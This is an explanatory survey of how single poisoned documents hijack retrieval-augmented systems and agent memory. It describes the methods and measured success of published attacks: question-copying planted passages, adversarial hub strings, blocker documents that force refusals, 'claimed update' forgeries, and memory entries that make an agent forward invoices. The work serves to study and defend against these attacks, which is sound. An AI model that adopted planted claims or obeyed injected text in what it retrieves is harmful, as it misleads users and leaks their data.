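# How far and how long a single poisoned document affects retrieval-augmented systems and agent memory

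## How retrieval and agent memory work, and how damage from one document is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from a document store before it answers a question. The store can supply information missing from the model's training data, which goes out of date and leaves out nearly everything private. For example, it can hold this morning's price list. Search engines, customer-service bots and office assistants use RAG. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a calendar, use a similar method for their memory, which consists of notes they save in one session and look up in later ones.

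In both retrieval and agent memory, whoever writes the text that the system looks up has some influence over its answers. A poisoned document is one that somebody places in a store, or publishes where a system will fetch it, to change the system's answers or actions. The attacker does not have to touch the model or the user's question. The damage depends partly on the attacker's skill, but also on factors such as how many people ask about the document's subject and how long the document stays in place.

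### One question through a RAG system

GOV.UK Chat is a RAG system, described in some detail by its builders, that answers questions from the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (2026) launched it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. Suppose a user asks it "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UTR is the number the tax office uses to identify a taxpayer).

Retrieval systems do most of their work before anyone asks a question. According to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system at its pilot stage in October 2025, the website had more than 700,000 pages. The service removed types of document that were likely to contain personal data, which left about 100,000, and software then split those at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. Chunks usually run to between 100 and 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part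 of one), according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). In OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the company's developer guide to its search service, the default is 800 tokens with an overlap of 400 between neighboring chunks, so almost every sentence appears in two chunks.

One document is therefore several entries in the index, and each competes for retrieval on its own. *Confundo* (2026), a study of poisoning under practical conditions, stresses that real systems do not index documents verbatim, and a cut in the wrong place can separate parts of a planted text that only work together.

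Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When the UTR question arrives, the system embeds it as well, and the retriever compares it with the stored chunks. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text T for a question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the two embeddings. Sim can be the cosine of the angle between them, which approaches 1 as they come to point the same way. OpenAI's guide illustrates the effect with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question and scores 65% on meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares plenty of words and scores 28%.

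This score doesn't reflect whether a text is true or who wrote it, so a false statement about UTRs that uses the right vocabulary can be as close to the question as a true one. Some developers account for other factors afterwards. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a second ranking step that uses metadata to favor current pages and to weight some types of document above others.

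The retriever then passes on the top-k, the k highest-scoring chunks. OpenAI's service returns at most ten by default, and developers can raise the limit to fifty. With k at ten, a store the size of GOV.UK Chat's would have 699,990 chunks left out of the prompt. The system combines the chosen chunks and the question into a single prompt, and the generator (the language model) writes an answer from it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) calls this prompt the augmented query. GOV.UK Chat instructs its generator to rely on GOV.UK guidance alone, and shows the user links to the pages behind the answer. The instruction reduces fabrication, but it would also make the generator rely more on a false page if one got into the store.

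### When the system writes its own documents

Unlike a document store, which changes when its editors change it, an agent's memory changes as the agent works. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, as *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) points out, so whatever the agent has "learned" is text it will read again.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, describe the cycle as retrieve, interact, write. Let M_{t−1} be the memory as the previous session left it and x_t the user's new request. The system first searches memory for anything relevant:

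c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

It puts the result c_t in front of the request. The agent then reads emails, calls tools and replies, all of which makes up the session's record τ_t. At the end the system updates its memory from that record:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Some agents write to memory more often than this. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) examines a design in which planning is a separate stage and the agent writes to memory at the end of each pass through its loop, so a single conversation can produce many entries.

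In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) explains that a well-designed update U not only appends entries but also summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. The developer may set the rules for this in advance or leave the decisions to the model. Du's main worry is feedback. The agent's actions determine what enters memory, which then shapes its later actions, so one bad entry can affect many later steps.

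Yang and colleagues describe an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

Persistence is how long a poisoned document, or a copy derived from it, keeps affecting outputs. Agent memory also allows propagation, which happens when the agent writes poisoned content into entries that did not originally contain it. For example, an agent that obeys a poisoned note and then saves an account of what it did has created a second poisoned note. A poisoned document can persist in a plain document store but normally does not propagate, because answers generated from the store are not saved back into it.

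### Who can write to the store

Attack experiments generally start with the poisoned document already in place. *ToxicRAG* (2026) states that its attacker may add one document for each targeted question, and that it does not evaluate whether any particular deployment would permit this. In practice, that depends on who has write access.

A closed knowledge base, such as a company's library of signed-off policies or GOV.UK Chat's store, accepts text only from vetted staff. A semi-open one has many contributors who are known or partly vetted, as in a company wiki or a ticket system that stores customers' messages beside engineers' notes. An open one accepts text from anyone. Wikipedia comes close to this, and the web as a whole is the extreme case.

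Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, make much the same distinctions in a catalog of 41 risks. They label the source of a store's text INTERNAL, AUTHENTICATED or OPEN, with OPEN covering both the Internet and untrusted outside suppliers. Internal sourcing makes four of the risks less likely, including corpus poisoning, but eliminates none. Authenticated sourcing gets the same ratings as open sourcing. That seems harsh for a company wiki, where each edit has a name attached, though a login only identifies the writer and doesn't check the text.

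Closed stores still have some exposure to insiders, whom Zou and colleagues list among the people who could plant text in a private enterprise database. More generally, the operator of a RAG system chooses the retriever, the generator and the instructions but may have little control over incoming text. In the threat model of *DenialRAG* (2026), that text can come from editors, indexers, third parties or colleagues. For open stores, *InceptionRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and public forum posts as ways to plant text. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

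Agent memory doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Only the agent has permission to write to it, but the agent writes from what it has read, so in practice its memory is open to anyone whose emails it reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sources also include web pages and tool outputs, and that current systems have no robust way of tracking where an entry came from.

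### The two conditions for a poisoned document

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet to affect the answer to a given question. The retrieval condition is that the text is among the top-k results for that question. The generation condition is that the generator gives the text's claim as its answer. They test the second condition by giving the model only the planted text. If the model produces the attacker's answer in that test, it is more likely to do so when other passages are present, but not certain to, since the top-k results in a real store will often include correct passages that contradict the planted one.

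A document can meet either condition without the other. Zou and colleagues discuss earlier work in which strings of meaningless characters were retrieved for many different questions but could not make a model give an answer the attacker chose. A persuasive forgery might make the model give that answer, but it has no effect if the retriever doesn't match its subject to the question.

A document can change the generator's output in two ways. It can offer false evidence, such as a passage naming the wrong person as a company's chief executive, which the model repeats because it is designed to answer from the passages it is given. Or it can carry hidden instructions that tell the model what to output or do, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains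 that an indirect injection sits in a document or web page and reaches the model through retrieval, where the model may treat it as trusted context.

The difference matters mainly for detection. A filter can look for instructions in a reference document because they are unusual there, but a false fact in ordinary prose has no such mark. Dash and colleagues describe memory entries of this sort as semantically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. The invoice email falls somewhere in between, since it is an instruction written as a statement of fact about what the user likes. Below, "adoption" means that a model either repeats a planted claim or obeys a planted command.

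### From attack success rate to expected damage

Most experiments report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Studies differ in what they count as a match to that answer. The ASR is hard to interpret without the poison budget, the number of planted documents per targeted question. Zou and colleagues' headline results use five planted documents per question, while *ToxicRAG* uses one.

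Memory studies use additional measures because the harm comes later than the exposure. Dash and colleagues use ASR for the share of attempts that put the attacker's instruction into memory, and separately compute the share of those successful writes that influence a later session. Yang and colleagues count only what happens after the session in which the agent first encounters the poison. Their "behavioral reach" is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved at least once in that later period, and their task-level version is the share of all later tasks on which it is achieved. The two can differ widely. If ten runs have ten later tasks each and the poison takes effect on one task in every run, the first measure is 100% and the second is 10%.

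Counting the people misled requires the blast radius as well as these rates. The blast radius is the number of questions, users or later tasks whose outcome one document changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate attacks on a fixed list of known questions from attacks that aim at an aggregate effect, such as swaying the answers to whatever people ask about a topic. Of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, 31 covered aggregate attacks. Only 2 of the 56 defense papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers did, so researchers know much more about stopping attacks on known questions than about stopping aggregate ones.

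A single quantity puts reach and duration on the same scale:

**expected wrong answers = days active × the sum over questions of (times asked per day × chance of retrieval × chance of adoption once retrieved)**

The last two terms can be multiplied without assuming they are independent, because the last is already conditional on the one before it. The formula assumes that the rates stay constant from day to day, and it counts all wrong answers equally, whether they concern a film's release date or a drug dose.

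Two examples with invented numbers illustrate the calculation. The first document targets one question, which users ask 20 times a day. The retriever returns the document 95% of the time, and the generator then adopts it 60% of the time, which gives 20 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 11.4 wrong answers a day, or 342 in 30 days. The second document is vague and unconvincing, but the retriever returns it for 20% of the 10,000 questions the system receives each day. The generator then adopts it 1% of the time, which gives 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 20 wrong answers a day, or 600 in 30 days.

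The second document does more harm than the first, although the first succeeds 57% of the time on its own question and the second succeeds on only 0.2% of the questions put to the system. Many experimenters would dismiss a rate of 0.2% as failure. Even if the first document were always retrieved and always adopted, it would only match the second, at 20 × 30 = 600, because a narrow attack can't succeed more times than people ask its question.

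Both totals assume that the document is already in the store. Comparing a policy library with the open web requires multiplying each total by the chance that the document gets in, which the attack experiments mostly set to one. Defenses can act on any of the terms. Provenance checks, which look at where a document came from, can keep a poisoned document out or help staff find and remove it sooner. Consensus among the retrieved documents lowers the chance of adoption, and anomaly detection can remove a suspicious passage before the generator reads it.

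For agent memory, later tasks take the place of questions, and the chance of retrieval and the days active behave differently. Some agents skip the search. HERMES, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, so the chance of retrieval is close to one for any entry that survives. Where poison propagates, the days active run until the last copy is gone, even if the original entry is deleted earlier.

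## How one document gets retrieved, and for how many questions

An attacker can easily get a planted document into the top-k for a single question whose wording they know, but getting one document there for thousands of different questions is much harder. How much harder depends on the retriever.

### Repeating the question

Retrievers rank documents by their similarity to the question, so a document that repeats the question's wording tends to rank near the top, whatever else it contains.

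Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much of a planted document's rank comes from the copied question and how much from the text after it. They used two public test collections, SciFact (300 scientific claims and 5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (323 health queries and 3,633 documents). For each query they planted one, three or five documents and checked whether any reached the top ten. They tested four retrievers: BM25, a keyword retriever that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight; latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older embedding method; a hybrid of the two; and BGE-small, a modern embedding model. They did not run a generator, so their results cover only retrieval.

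Under the hybrid retriever, a single planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact query and for 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. Planting five raised the NFCorpus figure only to 91.0%, but the extra documents pushed more relevant documents out of the top ten. Before the attack, 66.3% of SciFact queries had at least one relevant document in the top ten. One planted document lowered this to 64.7%, and five lowered it to 54.7%.

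The documents were retrieved mainly because they contained a copy of the question. Under BGE-small, sets of five documents containing only the query reached the top ten for every query in both collections. When the researchers added hostile instructions, the rate stayed at 100% on SciFact and fell to 98.8% on NFCorpus. For retrieval, the instructions are just extra words that, if anything, weaken the match with the query.

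Attackers often won't know a query's exact wording, but a rough guess can be enough. On 162 longer SciFact queries, Sung and colleagues planted documents that shared only two randomly chosen words with the query, about a fifth of its meaningful words. With five such documents, at least one reached the hybrid retriever's top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four shared words, the figure was 89.5%. These collections are tiny, though. In a store of millions, many more genuine documents would share two or four words with any question, so partial matches would probably do worse.

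A document that contains the full question can still be retrieved from a store of millions of passages. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each targeted question, with the question as its title. The documents averaged 40 words. They reached the top five results for 97% of targeted questions in a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and for 99% in a store of 8.8 million web passages.

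### Retriever type, depth and chunk size

The RAG system's settings also affect these odds. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two generators. They used 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and MS MARCO, a set of real web searches. A language model wrote each planted passage as an encyclopedia-style paragraph that opened with the question and a false answer.

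They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each setting changed the chance that a planted passage reached the top-k:

| Setting | Compared with | Change in chance of retrieval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based retriever | BM25 | −17.0 |
| Dense retriever (BGE) | BM25 | −4.0 |
| MS MARCO questions | HotpotQA questions | −10.3 |
| k = 3 | k = 2 | +4.2 |
| k = 5 | k = 2 | +9.2 |

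A dense retriever compares embeddings, and a graph-based one follows links between related documents. BM25 did worst against the planted passages because it directly rewards copied words, which those passages contained. The dense and graph-based retrievers did better mainly on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, all three retrievers returned the planted passages nearly every time at larger k.

A larger k makes a planted passage more likely to be retrieved, but it also lets in more genuine passages that may contradict it. That may be why k was among the five strongest influences on retrieval but not among the five strongest on the attack's final success. Pereira and colleagues found a similar competition between databases. Adding a second, clean copy of the collection lowered the best planted passage by about 1.7 places, because every genuine passage now appeared twice. Poisoning the second copy as well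 reversed almost all of that drop.

Changing how documents were chunked made no consistent difference. The study compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, with overlaps of 64 and 100, and a planted paragraph probably fits in a single chunk of either size. The result is therefore weak evidence about a system like GOV.UK Chat, where some chunks may be short enough to split a paragraph, or about OpenAI's search service, whose default overlap is much larger.

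### How far a one-question document reaches

A document that matches one question closely enough to rank first for it matches most other questions poorly, so it isn't retrieved for them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding 100 of their one-question documents to the Wikipedia store at once and asking 100 unrelated questions. None of the documents entered the top five for any of them. With only 100 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The system answered 62 of the questions correctly before the documents were added and 61 afterwards.

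Even at a rate of 3.7%, a system that receives 10,000 unrelated questions a day would retrieve one of these documents for at most 370 of them. That averages about four questions a day for each of the 100 documents, and a retrieved document may still not affect the answer. A document about the chief executive of one company is very unlikely to affect answers about another company.

These test questions were unrelated, however, because they came from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches on all sorts of subjects. People who write to a company help desk ask the same few things in many different ways. In a more crowded test, Sung and colleagues planted five documents for every query at once, which on NFCorpus came to 1,615 documents, or 31% of the store. When only a query's own five documents were planted, LSA put at least one of them in the top ten for 82.4% of queries. In the crowded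 store, the figure for any planted document was 96.6%, and planted documents took an average of 7.2 of the ten places. That is more than the five written for each query, so some queries were evidently retrieving documents written for others. The size of the effect is unrealistic, because few attackers could write nearly a third of a store and few modern systems rely on LSA, but planted documents can clearly be retrieved for questions other than their own when the questions are similar.

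### Passages meant for every question

Some attackers try to write a passage that the retriever returns for almost any question. In the best-known early result, *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used a retriever's internal weights to search for 50-token strings that scored highly against a large set of sample questions. The strings read as gibberish. Against Contriever, a dense retriever from Meta, a single string reached the top twenty results for 84.2% of Natural Questions queries that the search had not used.

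That well-known number is for Contriever. In the same experiment, one string reached 1.0% of queries on the retriever ANCE and none on DPR, another widely used model. It took 500 strings to reach at least half the queries on every dense retriever tested. BM25, a keyword retriever, was immune, although it is the retriever most exposed to copied questions. It relies on a question's rare words appearing in the document, and 50 tokens can't hold the rare words of thousands of questions.

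Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the work in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* and largely confirmed it, finding 80.1% for one string on Contriever. The main disagreement was over a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, for which the original paper reported 0.5% and the reproduction found 48.4%. Li et al. suspect the 0.5% is a typo.

They also found a likely reason for Contriever's weakness. Contriever scores a passage p for a question q by the dot product of their embeddings:

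q · p = |q| × |p| × cos θ

Here |q| and |p| are the lengths of the two embeddings and θ is the angle between them. Cosine scoring uses only the angle, but a dot product also increases with length. In one collection, Contriever's embeddings had an average length of 1.69 for normal passages and 8.51 for planted ones. |q| is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, a genuine passage of average length that matches the question almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.9, scores 0.9 × 1.69 = 1.52. A planted passage of average length with a cosine of only 0.2 scores 0.2 × 8.51 = 1.70 and ranks higher.

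Retrievers have changed since 2023, and many of the best are now adapted from large language models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tests the attack on six of these and on two retrievers of the older kind, Contriever and the more recent BGE-M3. As before, the attacker has full access to the model's weights. The table shows the share of unseen questions for which at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top twenty.

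| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The retest used 10 or 50 passages, so a single passage would presumably do worse than these figures. The attacker also has to know which retriever the system uses. In every pair tested, passages built for one retriever succeeded less than 1% of the time in a store searched by another.

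Modern retrievers can still be vulnerable. Fifty passages reached 43.8% of HotpotQA questions on Linq. Nobody has explained GTE's perfect record, partly because its developers have not published the details of its training. A 0% result shows only that this search method found no working passage, and a better method might find one.

### Hubs

Passages that match almost everything are extreme examples of hubs, which are points that are near neighbors of very many others. A few hubs arise in spaces with hundreds of dimensions even without an attacker, and they are a nuisance because they keep appearing in results where they don't belong.

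In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) made the original measurement of a single deliberate hub, in a system that finds images from text captions. They used a sample of 100 captions to alter one image slightly, then added it to a gallery of 5,000. When they searched with 25,000 captions, the altered image came first for 21,136 of them, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub in the gallery.

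A little geometry shows how this can happen. Scale every question's embedding to length 1 and take the average of them all. If the questions were spread evenly in all directions, they would cancel out and the average would be close to zero. In practice they bunch together on one side of the space, so the average points somewhere, and a document whose embedding points the same way is moderately close to all of them. For a large set of questions, the relation is

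**average cosine between the center and the questions = √(average cosine between pairs of questions)**

If two random questions have an average cosine similarity of 0.2, the center of the questions has an average cosine similarity of about 0.45 (√0.2) with them. By this measure, a document at the center is more than twice as similar to a typical question as another random question is.

An altered image outranks the correct one only if it is closer to the caption. In Zhang and colleagues' main system, the center had an average cosine of 0.454 with the captions, while the correct images averaged only 0.311 with their own captions. The altered image didn't reach the center, but at 0.392 it was still closer to the typical caption than the correct image was.

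This gap comes largely from matching text to images, which such models embed in separate regions. When Zhang and colleagues used the same model to search for images with other images, a planted hub came first for only 5.5% of searches. It reached the top ten for 87.7%, but the gallery held just 200 images. Text-to-text retrieval is more like image-to-image search than text-to-image search, so the figure of 21,136 shouldn't be applied to a store of documents.

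Text stores can contain hubs. In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) planted five in a collection of financial text to test a detection tool, and the retriever returned them far more often than ordinary documents. However, they chose the hubs' embeddings directly, whereas an attacker has to find words that produce such an embedding. Text can only be changed a whole word at a time, not by tiny amounts across thousands of pixels like an image, which may account for part of the resistance that modern text retrievers showed in the 2026 retest.

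### Breadth against influence

A false release date for one film is irrelevant to every other question, however often the retriever returns it, and a short passage can't hold thousands of lies. The words that carry a message also take up space that could hold words that get the passage retrieved. When Zhong and colleagues required their string to begin with a fixed conspiracy slogan, the share of questions for which Contriever retrieved it fell from 84.2% to 11.7%.

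Even a retrieval rate of 11.7% would mean 1,170 retrievals a day in a system that receives 10,000 daily questions. If the slogan altered 1% of those answers, it would change about 12 a day, roughly the same as the 11.4 from the one-question document in the earlier example. Being retrieved for many questions would make up for rarely changing the answer, but only on a retriever as vulnerable as Contriever.

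An attacker can also target a topic. Zhang and colleagues sorted their captions into 1,000 groups by meaning and built hubs for single groups. These hubs came first for every caption in their own group and for 8.6% of captions overall. Hubs built around a single word were weaker but more contained. They came first for 28.6% of captions with that word and reached the top ten for only 0.7% of all captions. Topic attacks seem the most concerning, because one false claim, such as that a drug is unsafe, can bear on every question people ask about that drug.

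The trade-off is also weaker when the attacker wants the same result for every question. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes attacks that send users to a malicious website, trigger a harmful command or stop the system from answering. With 100 planted texts in a store of millions, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of about 2,000 varied questions, a ratio of one text for every 20 questions. Planting five documents per question, as Zou and colleagues did for their main results, would take about 10,000 documents.

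### Documents that block an answer

A refusal is the simplest output that fits any question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studies "blocker" documents, which make a RAG system decline to answer. The system may say that it lacks the information, or that answering would be unsafe, even though the passages with the answer are still in its context. A business might use a blocker document to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary.

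Each blocker, a document designed to stop the system from answering, contained the text of one question. The retriever ranked it in the top five for that question more than 97% of the time, and never for the other test questions. The attacker could query the system and edit the document repeatedly, but did not know which retriever or generator the system used. Across six small open models, a single blocker stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered. These blockers contained no explicit instruction to refuse. Documents that simply told the model to refuse worked better on some models and much worse on others, blocking between 5% and 90% of answers.

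A blocker tuned to one of the six generators rarely worked on another, with a success rate of at most 19%. Shafran and colleagues also tuned blockers directly against three commercial models, using ten questions, and blocked three answers from GPT-4o mini, one from GPT-4o and three from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and the companies have since replaced all three models.

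A blocked answer is harder to notice than a false one, because language models often decline to answer for ordinary reasons and a user can't fact-check a refusal. The researchers found that models with higher scores on standard safety tests were more vulnerable to blocking, probably because training had made them more likely to refuse. Estimating the harm from a blocker requires counting the answers that users should have received but didn't, since a count of wrong answers would miss them.

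## How one retrieved document outweighs correct ones

A planted document that reaches the top-k results usually appears alongside genuine passages, some of which give the correct answer. Early attackers planted enough documents to crowd out the genuine ones. More recent attackers plant only one, so their success depends on what they write in it about the correct answer.

### Five documents in a store of millions

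Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack is the baseline for every later attack in this section. With five planted texts per targeted question, it succeeded about 90% of the time in stores of millions of texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, it succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO.

The Natural Questions store held about 2.7 million texts, so the five planted ones made up roughly 0.0002% of it. That share is a misleading measure of their influence, because the model read only the top five results, and on average 4.8 of those were planted. Nearly all the evidence it read supported the false answer, so it is unsurprising that it usually gave that answer.

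A larger document store gives little protection. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, almost eight times as many as before, and still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets. A planted text competes only with genuine passages that match the same question, so millions of passages on other subjects don't add competition. The attacker's workload does grow with the number of targeted questions, because each one needs its own five texts.

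The effect of planting more texts depends on k, the number of texts the model is given. With k at five, the attack's success rate rose as Zou and colleagues planted up to five texts, then leveled off because the model couldn't read more than five. When they kept five planted texts and raised k to 50, those texts made up about a tenth of what the model read, and the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for a tenth of the evidence, although the five texts supported one another.

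### From five documents to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that planting many documents takes considerable resources and is easy to notice. To gauge what a single poisoned document would have to outweigh, they counted how many of the top five passages supported the correct answer for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. Most queries had fewer than three, and only a few had as many as four.

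In the CorruptRAG paper's tests on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG limited to one text per question had a success rate of 52% to 69% across four OpenAI models. CorruptRAG, the attack the paper introduces, reached 85% to 97% with one document. The main difference is that a PoisonedRAG text states the false answer as fact and leaves out the correct one, while a CorruptRAG text mentions the correct answer and describes it as outdated.

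Other attacks use different arguments. AuthChain, described in *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), attributes the false answer to a respected institution and gives it a recent date. The attack in *DenialRAG* names the correct answer and explains why it is supposedly a mistake. *ToxicRAG* combines a claimed update with a list of invented endorsements. MONOLOGUE, built by Zhao and colleagues, presents the correct answer as an earlier record and then reports a correction to it. One of its documents says that a television season was first listed with 23 episodes (the correct number) and that studio records later confirmed 24. The model answered 24 and repeated the story of the correction.

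The table shows what each attack achieved on Natural Questions in its own paper, without defenses.

| Attack | Main argument | Success with one document | Generators tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | Claimed update | 85–97% | Four OpenAI models |
| AuthChain | Borrowed authority | 74–81% | Six models, including GPT-4o |
| DenialRAG | Outright contradiction | 44–89% | Eight models, including GPT-5.5 |
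| ToxicRAG | Claimed update with several authorities | 86–91% | Four small models |
| MONOLOGUE | Claimed update | 52–82% | Four open-weight models |

These ranges can't be used to rank the attacks. When *DenialRAG* retested CorruptRAG on GPT-4o with Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 85% for the same version in its original paper. AuthChain's success rate fell from 81% to 51% on the same model and dataset. All three papers used five retrieved passages and a version of the Contriever retriever. The retest kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, which makes the task harder, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points. The results may also differ because each paper generates its own planted documents and because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

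ToxicRAG's high figures come from very small stores. Its Natural Questions store contained only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. Planted documents made up nearly half the store and 47% of what the model read, and more than half of the planted documents it read had been written for other questions. On MS MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages, the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time. That result is probably the better guide to how the attack would do elsewhere.

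### A comparison on the same questions

Zhao and colleagues compared five attacks under the same conditions, each using one document per question, with no defense in place. The fifth, "direct command", is a prompt injection that tells the model to give the false answer. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which received five passages as input. A second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The researchers checked 150 of these judgments by hand and found that 98% were right.

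| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 34% | 33% | 14% |
| Direct command | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| AuthChain | 58% | 63% | 33% |
| CorruptRAG | 65% | 49% | 60% |
| MONOLOGUE | 82% | 82% | 40% |

On Natural Questions, MONOLOGUE succeeded on 22 questions where CorruptRAG failed, and CorruptRAG succeeded on 5 where MONOLOGUE failed, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of MONOLOGUE's failures happened after retrieval. When the retriever returned the MONOLOGUE document, the model adopted its claim 84.5% of the time. Combined with the 97% retrieval rate from the previous section, this gives an overall success rate of about 82% (0.97 × 0.845).

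CorruptRAG came first on MS MARCO, and the gap is also too large to attribute to chance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the dataset's keyword-heavy questions favor documents that repeat the keywords. If so, the advantage can't come from retrieval, because the retriever returned MONOLOGUE's document almost every time on this dataset too.

The genuine passages may have been better for MS MARCO than for Natural Questions. Without any attack, the system correctly answered 87 of the 100 MS MARCO questions but only 66 of the Natural Questions ones. PoisonedRAG and AuthChain also did much worse on MS MARCO, while CorruptRAG and the direct command, which both tell the model to disregard its other sources, did about equally well on both datasets. These results would fit the explanation that clear correct evidence outweighs a false document unless the document gives the model a reason to ignore that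 evidence. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and MONOLOGUE, which also gives such a reason, doesn't fit it easily.

The 82% is also specific to one small model. Zhao and colleagues ran the same comparison on three more generators, up to Llama 3 70B, for a total of twelve combinations of model and dataset. MONOLOGUE, CorruptRAG and AuthChain each came first in four of them. On average, MONOLOGUE succeeded 60% of the time, CorruptRAG 56% and AuthChain 53%, compared with 41% for the direct command and 27% for PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, MONOLOGUE was the best attack only against Llama 3.1 8B.

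MONOLOGUE's attacker also questions the system beforehand to learn which sources it relies on, then tailors the document to them. Without this step, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 73% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 77% on HotpotQA, and rose from 40% to 41% on MS MARCO. None of these differences was statistically significant, so an attacker who can't query the system may do nearly as well.

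### Why a claimed update persuades

Earlier attackers usually avoided mentioning the correct answer. According to *DenialRAG*, they assumed that naming it would make the model draw on what it had learned in training and reject the planted document. The newer attacks suggest this was a mistake. If the correct answer is in the model's training data or another retrieved passage, the planted document conflicts with it whether or not the document mentions it.

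When a planted document simply contradicts the other sources, the model has to choose between them, and the correct answer often has more support. A planted document that claims to update the answer removes the need to choose. If it states that the answer was 23 until somebody revised the records, a passage that gives 23 is merely old, and even supports the planted document's account of what people used to believe. A RAG system should normally prefer a recent correction to an older record, and the text alone doesn't show whether the correction is real.

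Zhao and colleagues tested parts of this explanation by writing six versions of their document for the same 100 Natural Questions targets. The versions differed in how they treated the correct answer and in whether they included a story explaining the new answer.

| Treatment of the correct answer | Without a story | With a story |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 55% | 60% |
| Denied | 64% | 73% |
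| Accepted as the earlier answer | 65% | 82% |

Poisoned documents that addressed the correct answer succeeded more often than those that left it out. The full attack succeeded on 24 questions where the version with a story but no mention of the correct answer failed, and the reverse happened on only 2.

The evidence that accepting the correct answer works better than denying it is weaker. Without a story, the two were nearly equal. With a story, acceptance was 9 points ahead, but only because 15 questions favored acceptance and 6 favored denial. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). It is plausible that models resist contradiction but accept updates, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

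The ablation in *DenialRAG* also supports the first finding. Removing the denial from its documents, so that they only asserted the false answer, lowered average attack success across four models from 79% to 58.5% on Natural Questions and from 70% to 52% on MS MARCO. But these denials also explain why older sources got the answer wrong, much as a claimed update would, so the two categories overlap in practice. Both kinds of document give the model a reason to discount the correct passages.

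### Results on newer models

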